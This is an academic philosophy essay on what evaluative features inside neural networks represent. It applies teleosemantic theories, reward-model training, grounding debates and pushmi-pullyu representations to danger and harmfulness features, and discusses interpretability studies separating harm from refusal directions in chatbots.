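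Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that having enough of the central features is itself a shared pattern, which we could write out as a long disjunction. Tsu objects that a disjunction can't explain why some cases are more typical than others, because every case that satisfies it does so equally. Tsu is right about disjunctions, but similarity to a prototype is also a pattern, and it comes in degrees.

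An example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, the chapter by Jackson, Pettit and Smith, shows how this could work. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and we change them back. It may look as if no rule could keep up with us. But suppose that an act is wrong when this score is above zero:

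score = 1 × promises broken + 10 × lives lost − 10 × lives saved

The broken promise alone scores 1, so the act is wrong. Saving one life lowers the score to −9, and five deaths then raise it to 41. One simple pattern fits all three judgements, and the last act's higher score makes it a clearer case of wrongdoing than the first.

A particularist will point out that the rule fails in other cases, such as when it condemns someone for breaking a promise to strangle a neighbour's cat. We could add a term for immoral promises and another for promises made under threat, but Tsu gives a case where the threat is justified because it stops someone from harming innocent people. Tsu argues that the list will grow beyond what any person can manage. A network with billions of weights doesn't have our limits, so this objection applies more to human rules than to the existence of a pattern.

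### What a network's success would show

Suppose researchers train a network on 10,000 descriptions of acts, each paired with people's verdicts. None of the descriptions contains an evaluative word. The network then agrees with people on 95% of new descriptions. Since its answer is a fixed calculation from the tokens, the descriptions must contain some pattern that matches the verdicts in most ordinary cases. This would be good evidence that people could also learn "wrong" from a natural pattern, although it wouldn't show that they do.

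A network that gets 95% of cases right wouldn't refute shapelessness. The 5% it gets wrong might be the very cases that particularists care about. Tsu mentions a man who has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on their date, which makes their colour morally important. Few training sets will contain anything similar. The network also learned from the verdicts of people who already had a moral outlook. McDowell doubted that we could find the right grouping "independently of an evaluative outlook", and a network that copies such people hasn't found it independently. If their verdicts were mistaken, the pattern it learned would match what they call wrong rather than what is wrong.

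Failure would also prove little, because a network that matched people's judgments on only 60% of new cases might have had too few examples or descriptions that left out relevant facts.

Even if a network learned to classify acts as wrong, that would not show that one of its features represents wrongness. If there is a natural pattern that makes wrongness learnable, the feature may represent that pattern instead. The network's errors could help identify the pattern. If the network classifies a nurse's drawing blood as wrong but a painless fraud as acceptable, it has probably learned to detect pain.

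## Function-based theories of content and training as selection

A theory based only on causes and probabilities struggles to explain why a danger feature represents danger rather than alarming words and tokens, because these can predict the feature at least as well. Function-based theories, also called teleosemantics, explain content partly by why the system has the feature. For example, a heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is pumping, because hearts that pumped kept our ancestors alive. A heart is therefore defective if it can't pump, but not if it pumps normally without making noise. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea all use functions to explain what a state represents and when it misrepresents, but they disagree about which part of the system's history matters.

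### The frog's signal

In Fodor's example, a frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and the only such things in its pond are flies. Cells in the frog's visual system (the producer) produce a signal that makes another mechanism (the consumer) shoot out the tongue. When an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at it too.

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at its consumer, the system that uses the signal. Snapping survived in frogs because it fed them, and it fed them only when there was food in front of them. Whether the food was dark made no difference to whether it nourished the frog. The signal therefore represents food, which philosophers often call "frog food", and it misrepresents the pellet as food.

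On Millikan's theory, a signal doesn't have to be reliable to represent something. In one of her examples, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, which makes other beavers dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, the slap would represent danger, because diving has helped beavers only when there was danger. Usher's theory also allows many false alarms, but only if danger still has the strongest statistical link with the signal.

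Neander holds that a state's content depends on what the system producing it was selected to respond to. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains her view with toads. Natural selection favoured toads whose perceptual states responded to small, dark, moving things, because those toads caught more flies, so the states represent those things. On this view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and is merely unlucky that the pellet isn't food. It would be in error if the signal occurred when nothing small, dark and moving was there.

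In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea starts from outcomes that a system reaches in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or design has stabilised. Yetman mentions Shea's example of a squirrel that gets to a bird feeder under many different conditions. For Shea, a state's content is the condition whose relation to the state explains how the system reaches the outcome. The frog gets fed because its signal correlates with food at a certain place, so applying Shea's theory to the frog seems to give a content close to Millikan's. But Shea requires the system to exploit a correlation or a structural match, and he doesn't require the history to be evolutionary.

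| What sets off the signal | Food (Millikan, probably Shea) | Something small, dark and moving (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | correct |
| a lead pellet | error | correct |
| a large, pale, edible moth | correct | error |
| an electrode, with nothing in view | error | error |

Yetman thinks Shea ties representation too closely to success, since a driver who always holds his map upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map. Shea could reply that people make and keep maps because other readers succeed with them, so a map can have content even when one reader always fails.

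Carolyn Price applied a theory of Millikan's type to emotion in "Fearing Fluffy" (2006), which is about the content of the appraisal involved in fear. Suppose that Fluffy is a dog. The appraisal fixes your attention on Fluffy and gets you ready to run. Such responses helped our ancestors when the thing in front of them really threatened them, so the appraisal represents Fluffy as a threat, and it is wrong if Fluffy is harmless. This gives fear a standard of error that doesn't depend on what anyone calls it. Salivation also has a function, but a defender of this approach can say that saliva is a response and not a state that some consumer uses to choose a response. (Fear also tells us what to do as well as how things are, which complicates its content.)

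### How a training step could act as selection

A tiny hypothetical chatbot has a single danger feature. Earlier layers supply a number x, which is 1 when a message has a certain combination of words. The feature's activation is f = a × x, where a is the weight leading into the feature. A later layer multiplies f by another weight, v, and the logistic function turns the result into p, the probability that the chatbot urges the user to get help. The weight a is part of the feature's producer, and v is part of its consumer.

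Suppose that a is 0.2 and v is 0.5, and that a user reports an overdose, so x is 1. The feature's activation is 0.2, v × f is 0.1, and p is about 0.525. The right answer is to urge the user to get help, so the loss is −ln p, or about 0.64. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. With a step size of 1, the changes are

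change in v = (1 − p) × f ≈ 0.475 × 0.2 ≈ 0.10

change in a = (1 − p) × v × x ≈ 0.475 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.24

Now a is about 0.44 and v is about 0.60. On the same message, the feature is more than twice as active as before, p rises to about 0.56, and the loss falls to about 0.57. The feature helped with the answer, and training strengthened both the weight that produces it and the weight that uses it.

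The hot sauce message is next, and it also makes x equal to 1 although nobody needs help. The same calculation now lowers both weights to about 0.10 and 0.35, below their starting values. If most messages with those words describe real overdoses, the weights will still grow over many steps. The feature gains influence over the network's behaviour because it helps more often than it hurts, which is also roughly why snapping spread among frogs.

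Goldstein and Levinstein think this is enough for the function-based theories. They grant that mutations are random whereas training moves weights directly towards lower loss, but reply that both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems to answer the worry about randomness, but a larger difference is that natural selection acts on many frogs that reproduce, while gradient descent repeatedly alters one network. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that it is unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that the developers' design choices may count as selection, and note that on theories such as Shea's, learning is enough even without selection.

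Gradient descent can also strengthen a connection before it has done anything useful. If v were 0, the feature would have no effect on the answer, but training would still raise v because a slightly higher value would lower the loss. This conflicts with the idea that a trait has its function because of past successes. A defender of this idea can answer that later training steps preserve the connection because it now works, and that this later period gives the feature its function.

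A feature's survival doesn't show that training selected it. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks kept information about tense even when tense couldn't help them with their task. To show that a danger feature has a function, researchers would need evidence that it lowered the loss during training. They could switch it off in copies of the network saved at different stages of training and measure how much worse each copy does on the training data.

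Wu makes a more basic objection: function-based theories at some point assume a system already organised to represent things. In the tiny chatbot, v is only a number that multiplies another number, so calling it a "consumer" may assume what we wanted to explain. This is a fair challenge to the claim that training creates representation. But Wu separates the question of how a system comes to represent anything from the question of what its states represent, and a function-based theory might still answer the second for a network that does represent things.

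### One feature, three training histories

What a danger feature represents depends on what made it useful during training. Suppose developers train a network only to predict text, and one passage reads "They carried the lit barbecue into the tent and zipped the door shut. In the morning the ranger found them". A danger feature helps predict that the next word is "dead" or "unconscious". It helps just as much if the passage comes from a novel. If the feature improved predictions on 1,000 passages that described danger, and 300 of them were true reports, then real danger was present in only those 300. Described danger therefore explains the feature's success better than real danger does. The feature doesn't have to represent the characters' fear, since these campers felt none.

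Training rewards only next-token prediction, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the network's "proximate" function, in contrast to "ultimate" functions that involve the world, such as describing it accurately. On Millikan's account, predicting the right word is the success to be explained, as being fed is for the frog, and the feature's content is the condition that made this success possible. Here that condition is a fact about the story, so the feature represents that fact rather than just which words are coming next.

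Developers usually continue training a chatbot with human feedback. They collect several answers to the same message, ask people to rank them, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the usual loss for the reward model:

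loss = −ln σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ is the logistic function. If the reward model gives 2 to the answer that people preferred and 1 to the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it gives the scores the other way round, the loss is about 1.31. The formula has a term for what the judges preferred and none for what happened to the user's liver.

Approval therefore seems to explain the chatbot's success. But approval might itself be the success, and then we have to explain why warnings won approval. If the judges approve of a warning because the message describes a dangerous dose, the described danger explains the warning's success. This holds only to the extent that the judges recognise danger. If they miss the danger in taking 500 mg of Tylenol every hour and prefer a cheerful answer, training will weaken the feature's response to that message or the effect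 of that response. If this happens often, the feature succeeds because messages look dangerous to judges, who have their own biases.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic, because developers tell the judges to reward truthful answers. They conclude that the chatbot acquires the function of producing true statements, and misrepresents when it produces a false one. They add that the chatbot can have this function even if it is often wrong, just as prey animals often respond to predators that aren't there. Their argument is convincing for a question such as "Is 8,000 mg of Tylenol a safe daily dose?", whose answer a judge can look up. It is weaker for "I just took 8,000 mg of tylenol", because the judge sees only the text.

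Real damage can also shape a feature directly. A robot that carries dishes might lose reward whenever one breaks, and might have a feature that makes it slow down when a dish is about to slip. Slowing down delays the work, so it helps only when the dish really is at risk, whatever anyone has written or would say about it. Actual danger to the dishes therefore explains the feature's success. The feature would not represent danger to people unless injuries had also lowered the reward or something else had connected the two kinds of danger.

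In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as an example of a system trained on images, language, bodily states and actions together. They think at least some internal states in such systems persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about certain outcomes in the world.

Even the dish-carrying robot's reward depends on a measurement. If a microphone detects breakages, a dish that cracks quietly does not reduce the reward, and the feature may come to represent the risk of a loud crash rather than the risk of breakage. Natural selection does not depend on a measurement, since a frog that eats only pellets will starve whether or not anyone measures its meals.

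| Training | What training rewards | What best explains the feature's success |
|---|---|---|
| predicting text | the right next token | danger as described |
| pleasing human judges | answers like those the judges preferred | described danger that judges recognise, or their approval if they are often wrong |
| acting where damage lowers reward | fewer recorded breakages | danger itself, to whatever the reward counts |

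A chatbot usually goes through the first two of these in turn. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that a trait's function depends on why it survived recently rather than why it first appeared. On that view, human feedback could change what a feature represents even if its activations stayed almost the same.

### Whether text can give content about the world

So far we have assumed that a network trained on text can represent a danger that the text describes. Many philosophers doubt that it can represent anything except text. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for older AI systems in 1990, using the example of someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. They can look up each word, but will find only more Chinese words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the example in 2020 with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between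 two islands. The octopus becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can impersonate one of the islanders, yet it has never seen the coconuts they talk about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the connection between a representation and the world from other things that researchers call "grounding", such as a connection between a word and an image in the same system. They argue that only the first could solve Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but denies that they have solved the problem.

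Their own solution combines information with a history of training. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from people who know more. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of testimony. Training must also give the model's states the function of carrying the information, and their main example of such training is human feedback. In the later post, they argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough, especially in domains with strict rules, such as board games.

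Training on pictures doesn't automatically help a network represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link its word for "football" to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But it would still have access to the world only through people's experience, so if relying on people rules out content for a text model, it should rule out content for this network too.

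Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the sceptics that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model that keeps track of physics will predict a physics textbook better. They cite as evidence the work on Othello, in which Li and colleagues' probes had an error rate of 1.7%. In another test, the researchers left out one of the four possible opening moves during training, and the network did equally well on games that began with it, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation.

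However, Othello is unusually favourable to their case because a list of moves completely determines the board position, so the described board and the actual board can't differ. A message about an overdose, by contrast, can be false. The Othello result therefore supports the claim that prediction can select for states that track the situation behind a text, but it can't show whether such a state represents a real situation or only a described one.

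*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines whether a model's activations could also represent the world by matching its structure. Researchers have found that the similarities among a model's activations for colour words partly match those among the colours themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly found that, along certain directions, activations for events were in chronological order.

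Williams warns that such matches are easy to find and prove nothing by themselves. A match with colours might be a by-product of a match with how people use colour words. Researchers would need evidence that the system exploits the match and succeeds because of it. Rats seem to exploit a match of this kind in cells that respond to particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and some models of route planning explain how the rat could use this pattern to find a short path to a goal.

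We could test a danger feature in the same way. If its activation rises with the danger of different doses, researchers could scramble the order of these activations and see whether the model's advice gets worse in the corresponding way, for example by treating 4,000 mg as more urgent than 8,000 mg. The main difficulty, according to Williams, is that advice is still text. If the model's only task is to produce suitable text, a match with the structure of language might explain its success without a match with the structure of the world. Williams thinks text-based models may represent the world, but leaves the question to further evidence.

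Williams also doubts the appeal to indirect information, because people constantly use words when the things they refer to are absent, imaginary or in the past. This is a good reason not to infer a real overdose from the word "overdose", but it is less of a problem for general facts. Toxicologists measured what large doses do to the liver, and their findings have shaped thousands of other texts. A feature could carry information about which doses are dangerous even if most of the overdoses in its training text were fictional.

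*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words need a speaker's intentions to settle their meaning, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. Even if that is true, it mainly concerns the sentences a chatbot produces. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French still has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them. Likewise, a danger feature could have content even if the chatbot's warnings had no meaning.

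*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what this sort of content is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. For an evaluative feature, such content would let us tell an error from a correct response to something else, even if the network doesn't understand danger.

Arai and Tsugawa reject the shared assumption that meaning consists in representing the world. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it licenses. "This dose is dangerous" would get its meaning from its links to "don't take it" and "call a doctor". Text contains many such links, so on this view a model needs no contact with the livers that the dose would damage. But Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models. Consensus is a poor standard for judging errors about danger, because 500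 mg an hour would still poison people if everyone accepted that it was safe.

### When training selects the cue and the danger together

Function-based theories may only move the disjunction problem from the present into the past. If training on the 1,000 matched prompts selected the feature, it apparently did so equally for detecting danger and for detecting alarming words, just as evolution selected the frog's signal equally for detecting flies and for detecting small, dark, moving things.

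The usual reply comes from Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984), which describes a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through holes of different sizes. The smallest balls all happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom. But they get there because they are small, and painting them red would make no difference. Sober uses "selection for" for the property that causes the balls to get through, here smallness, and "selection of" for the balls that get through, which are also green.

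For the matched prompts, what explains the label "dangerous" depends on how the labels were made. If the labellers thought about the situation, they would have labelled the barbecue in the tent as dangerous despite its calm wording. The danger, rather than the alarming words, then explains their labels, even though the two always occurred together in training. If a program had made the labels by searching for words such as "deadly", the wording would have explained them.

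This helps Millikan more than Neander. Suppose that the trained feature responds only to alarming words. On Millikan's account, the chatbot's warnings succeeded because there was danger in the situations described, so the feature represents danger and is wrong about the hot sauce. On Neander's account, the mechanism that produces the feature came to respond to alarming words, so the feature represents alarming words and is right about the hot sauce. Both philosophers can accept the same facts about the network and its training and still disagree about whether it made a mistake. (Critics of Millikan add that contents like "food" are too abstract to explain what a frog actually does.)

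Sober's distinction leaves some ambiguity. For example, it may not settle whether a feature trained only on threats to people is in error when its activation stays low for the dog that ate dark chocolate. A function-based theorist can allow some vagueness here, just as we can know that a lead pellet isn't frog food without knowing exactly what counts as frog food.

### An identical network with no history

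In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson did but has no past. If content depends on history, Swampman's states have no content when he first appears, so his fear of a snake can't be mistaken.

Suppose a random number generator produced the exact weights of a trained chatbot by chance, which is possible but extremely unlikely. The accidental network would give the same answers as the trained one. Probes would find the same danger feature, and steering it would have the same effects. Yet on a strictly historical theory, this feature represents nothing, and its response to the hot sauce message is neither right nor wrong. A copy of the trained network's file does have representations on this theory, because its weights result from the original training, much as a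 young frog inherits its visual system from its ancestors.

Many people find this conclusion hard to believe, since the two networks work in exactly the same way. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but holds that he would acquire it as he learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success. This is plausible for Swampman, who will soon get feedback on his actions, but less helpful for an accidental chatbot if its weights never change again. Coelho Mollo and Millière count learning from examples within a conversation as real learning, even though the weights stay fixed, so on their view the accidental chatbot might gain some content for the length of the conversation.

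A defender of the historical view can also accept that the accidental network's feature has no content. The weights explain everything that either network does, so denying content to the accidental one leaves none of its behaviour unexplained. However, only the trained network has an explanation for why its answers are so often good. It warns people about overdoses because similar warnings succeeded before, whereas the accidental network does so by luck. We could still use the accidental network's feature as an alarm and call its response to the hot sauce a false alarm, but we would then be supplying the standard ourselves.

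The objection is harder to dismiss for anyone who hopes to determine a feature's content from the network alone. If the function-based theories are right, researchers with a complete map of the weights and activations would still need to know what text the developers trained the network on, what the judges saw and why they preferred the answers they did.

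## Features that both describe a situation and direct behaviour

On Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on what its consumer does with it. She also argues that many simple signals represent both a situation and what the consumer should do about it. If evaluative features work this way, a danger feature might represent both that a user is in danger and that the chatbot should urge the user to get help.

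Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. When a grocery list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list if it is an inventory, but in the bag's contents if it is a shopping list. Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the shopping list directive. She proposes that some representations are both at once, and names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

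### The hen's food call

When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks run to her. Running to the call has fed chicks only when there was food there, so the call's descriptive content is that there is food here now. The effect that explains why hens still make the call is that chicks come and eat, so its directive content is to come and eat. The call therefore has two standards, truth for its descriptive content and fulfilment for its directive content. A double-faced danger feature would have the same two:

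| Hen's call | Danger feature | Description | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| food, and the chicks come | an overdose, and the chatbot urges the user to get help | true | fulfilled |
| no food, but the chicks come | hot sauce, but the chatbot urges the user to get help | false | fulfilled |
| food, but the chicks stay away | an overdose, but the chatbot chats on | true | unfulfilled |
| no food, and the chicks stay away | hot sauce, and the chatbot chats on | false | unfulfilled |

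Millikan insists that a hen's food call is a single representation that both describes and directs, not a description joined to an instruction. By contrast, your belief that there is an umbrella in the closet gets you to fetch it only if you also want to stay dry and work out that the umbrella would help. You can also use the same belief to infer that Susan has returned the umbrella. Where the hen finds food directly determines where her chicks go, presumably without their forming a belief about food, recalling that they want to eat, and drawing a conclusion. An animal can't use pure descriptions or pure goals until it can combine them, so Millikan thinks representations that do both jobs are more primitive than either.

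Millikan's example of the honeybee's dance shows that there can still be stages between the signal and the behaviour. The dance varies with the location of the nectar, and the other bees' flight varies with the dance. There is some evidence that the dance first makes a bee mark the nectar on a map in its head. She still counts the dance as pushmi-pullyu, assuming the bee uses the mark only to fly there.

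### Fear and other evaluations

Fear seems to work similarly, since the appraisal Price describes both represents Fluffy as a threat and gets you ready to run. In *Embodied Emotions*, Hufendiek holds that all emotions are embodied, action-oriented representations. She contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that pride is the judgement "I am praiseworthy", which a person infers from the premises that everyone with a certain property is praiseworthy and that she has that property. Hufendiek objects that infants seem proud long before they can reason like this. A mother describes her eight-month-old son crawling across the room, pulling himself up on his toy box, and turning round with a big smile. But if we treat his pride as a mere reflex, we can't explain how pride can be appropriate or inappropriate. An action-oriented representation could be correct or incorrect without requiring any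 inference.

Fear still directs behaviour less specifically than the hen's call does. Someone who is afraid of a dog may run, freeze or climb onto a car, depending on what else she notices and believes.

Millikan suggests that thick words such as "rude" also both describe and direct. Calling a remark rude describes it as tending to produce a certain attitude in people of our community, and the word's function is to produce that attitude in the hearer. People keep using the word because hearers who examine such remarks for themselves come to share the attitude often enough. She offers this tentatively, since producing an attitude may be more than giving a direction. If a feature for offensiveness works the same way, it describes how people tend to react to a remark. The feature would then be correct in representing an innocent remark as offensive if most people in the community resented it.

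### A test for double-faced features

Millikan's idea suggests that a feature is double-faced if the same activity both varies with the situation and produces the response, with no separate step between them. Researchers can change the dose in a message to check whether the activity varies, and steer the feature to check whether it produces the response. It is harder to say what counts as a separate step, because a network usually has more layers between a feature and the output. Like the bee's map, these layers don't count unless another state of the network can direct the same activity to a different response.

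Suppose a chatbot answers "No" when a score is positive and "Certainly" when it is negative. Let f be the feature's activation, and let g depend on what the user has asked for. Here are two possible networks:

direct network: score = f

two-step network: score = g × f

An ordinary request sets g to 1, and a question about whether the request is harmful sets it to −1. If f is 2, the direct network outputs "No" in both cases. The two-step network outputs "No" for the request, which is a refusal, but "Certainly" for the question about harm. In the two-step network, f provides information and g determines how the chatbot uses it.

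A state that only switches the response off wouldn't count as a separate step. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga gives the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever when a light goes on, but does so only when hungry. Its representation of the light should still count as pushmi-pullyu.

### Harmfulness and refusal in language models

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, ran an experiment much like this on three open chatbots. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the fixed tokens between the request and the answer. At each point, they compared the activations for harmful requests that the chatbot refused with those for harmless requests it accepted. Harm and refusal always occur together in these examples, so the comparison can't separate them.

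Requests that are harmless but refused, or harmful but accepted, can help separate a feature that represents harmfulness from one that drives refusal. At the end of the request, the chatbot's activations for harmless requests it refused were mostly closer to those for the harmless group, and its activations for harmful requests it accepted were mostly closer to those for the harmful group. Just before the answer, the activations instead grouped by whether the chatbot refused the request.

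Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from just before the answer. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a similarity of only 0.01 or 0.02, so the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular but not entirely unrelated.

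Steering along either direction could make a chatbot refuse a harmless request. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two chatbots. The researchers then added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the chatbot had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", the right answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the chatbots towards "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

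By the test above, the harmfulness direction is more like a description than a pushmi-pullyu representation, because its effect depends on the question. The refusal direction is more directive, but it's unclear which behaviour it directs. "No" here states that the request is harmless, so it isn't a refusal. The direction may simply promote negative words, and Zhao and colleagues think it mainly encodes surface-level signals of refusal.

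The steering result may not hold for every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's replies. For Llama 3.1, the figure was 23% at first but fell to zero in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions at the same strength.

The similarity between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that it peaked around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 and dropped in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. The model detected harm in much the same way across languages, but its refusals varied from one language to another.

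Training can reduce the separation between the harm and refusal directions. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate both directions on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones, and the two became much more alike in the trained layers. If further training merged them completely, the same activity would vary with harm and produce refusal, much as the hen's call varies with food and brings the chicks.

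Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for a separation in the weights instead. They identified the weights that matter most for each of four abilities: producing harmful content, refusing requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. The four sets hardly overlapped. Setting the weights for producing harmful content to zero greatly reduced that ability and left the other three largely intact. The altered models refused more often, even when asked only to explain or detect harm, so the researchers had to account for the extra refusals when measuring those abilities. They claim only that the weights are necessary for an ability, not that they are its whole mechanism. Two abilities could also use different weights but depend on the same harmfulness feature.

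So "this is harmful" and "do not comply" can come apart. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill the lights, its harmfulness feature may be low, and correctly so, while its refusal feature is high. A researcher who had labelled the refusal feature "harm" would conclude that the chatbot mistook the request for a harmful one, when the mistake was in the response. (The refusal feature might have a descriptive side of its own. Millikan thinks human intentions are pushmi-pullyu, since they guide what we do and also tell us what we are going to do, so that we can plan around it. If later layers used the refusal feature to anticipate the chatbot's next words, it would resemble an intention.)

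Refusal may not depend on most of the moral information in a network. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests and copied the activity along 1 to 16 moral directions from one request into the other. In OLMo-3, copying more directions raised the effect on moral judgement from 5% to 66% of the effect of copying all the activity. The effect on refusal stayed between 22% and 27% from three directions onwards, close to the 33% produced by a single harm direction. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, copying the moral directions had similar effects on refusal (85%) and judgement (79%). The OLMo-3 result comes from only 42 pairs, and the uncertainty interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero.

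### A learned estimate of value

A system can also learn to evaluate situations through reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards and penalties for what it does. Many such systems estimate the value V(s) of each state s, which is the total reward they can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the system updates its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

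Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the step size, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the dish-carrying robot gives a value of −2 to carrying a leaning stack. A moment later the top dish is at the edge, a state that it values at −6. Nothing has broken yet, so r is 0. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, then

error = 0 + 0.9 × (−6) − (−2) = −3.4

new V(s) = −2 + 0.1 × (−3.4) = −2.34

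The estimate for the leaning stack has fallen before the robot has lost a dish.

This estimate has a clear correctness condition, which is that V(s) equals the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from then on. If a leaning stack leads at once to a breakage half the time, a breakage costs 10 and nothing else affects the reward, the correct value is −5. The robot's −2.34 is then too optimistic, whatever a researcher calls the estimate. But if the robot learns to slow down and breaks a dish only one time in ten, the correct value rises to −1, although the stack leans as much as before. The estimate represents how well this robot is likely to do, rather than how dangerous leaning stacks are in general.

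The estimate doesn't direct behaviour by itself. Many systems estimate a value for each action and usually choose the action with the highest value. If carrying on has a value of −5 and slowing down has a value of −1, the robot slows down, but if the only alternative has a value of −9, it carries on. The estimate of −5 is therefore more like a description, because the robot's response to it depends on the other estimates. But the robot doesn't need a separate desire to act on the estimate, as someone with a belief about an umbrella does, because its rule for choosing already favours higher values. The estimate falls somewhere between the umbrella belief and the hen's call.

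The error of −3.4 is a clearer case of a state that both describes and directs. It measures how far the old estimate was above the latest evidence, and it determines how far the estimate falls. In "Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational" (2014), Shea argued that such signals, which neuroscientists have also found in brains, represent something about the content of another representation. The error is about the robot's estimate and only indirectly about the dishes.

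Expected reward isn't always value, since the robot may correctly expect no penalty for a quiet crack that its microphone misses. The sign of the estimate can also mislead. Suppose the task never ends and the developers add 1 to the reward at every step. Every value then rises by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10, so −5 becomes 5, but the robot's choices needn't change. The number therefore doesn't show whether a situation is good or bad, only whether it is better or worse than another. (In a task that ends, the extra reward could change the robot's behaviour by making longer runs more attractive.)

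Expected reward seems to amount to value only when reward tracks how good or bad outcomes are, and does so because someone or something set it up that way. Suppose developers use a microphone to penalize a robot for breaking dishes because broken dishes are costly. The reward signal then fails if the microphone misses a quiet crack. Even when the signal works, the owner bears the loss, and the robot may have nothing at stake. The case for treating expected reward as value is stronger in animals, whose reward signals presumably evolved because they tracked what kept the animals alive.

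### Whether every feature is directive

Artiga argues that Millikan's theory makes far too many states pushmi-pullyu:

1. Every representation connects a producer with a consumer.
2. The consumer has the function of producing certain effects, and these succeed because some condition holds.
3. The representation describes that condition.
4. The representation directs whatever effects it is supposed to bring about.
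5. So every representation must be both descriptive and directive.

If this is right, any feature that training preserved for its effect on the output directs behaviour. That would include a feature for French text that makes a chatbot reply in French, so both describing a situation and directing behaviour wouldn't distinguish evaluative features from others.

Artiga argues against the usual reply that only a state with a tight connection to particular responses has directive content. In Artiga's example, some beavers respond to a tail slap by hiding, while others flee, rush to attack the predator, or stop to think. These responses help only if there is a predator, so the slap still describes a predator as present. But identifying that condition requires picking out a definite set of responses, one of which the slap is supposed to produce, so Artiga concludes that the slap directs that set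 of responses.

This is a good objection to a sharp line between descriptive and directive states, but "hide, flee, attack or think" is barely an instruction. Artiga allows that the directive content of tightly connected states may be much more definite. We can therefore treat directiveness as a matter of degree, with a state scoring higher the less the response to the same activity changes with the task. Evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that the refusal direction would score higher than the harmfulness direction. A feature that reliably makes a chatbot reply in French would also score high, so the measure doesn't distinguish evaluative features from other directive ones.

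### What the response reveals about content

Artiga's reasoning also supports the more useful proposal that a feature's effects help determine what it describes. He argues that a representation has definite descriptive content only if it is supposed to produce definite effects, because its content is whatever must be true for those effects to succeed.

Two chatbots trained on the 1,000 prompts in which danger and alarming wording always match could each have a feature with the same activations on every prompt. In one chatbot, the feature makes it urge the user to get help, which succeeds because the situation is dangerous. In the other, the feature makes it match the intensity of the user's language, which succeeds because the wording is alarming. On this proposal, the first feature represents danger and the second represents alarming wording. A theory based only on how the features vary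 with the prompts can't distinguish them.

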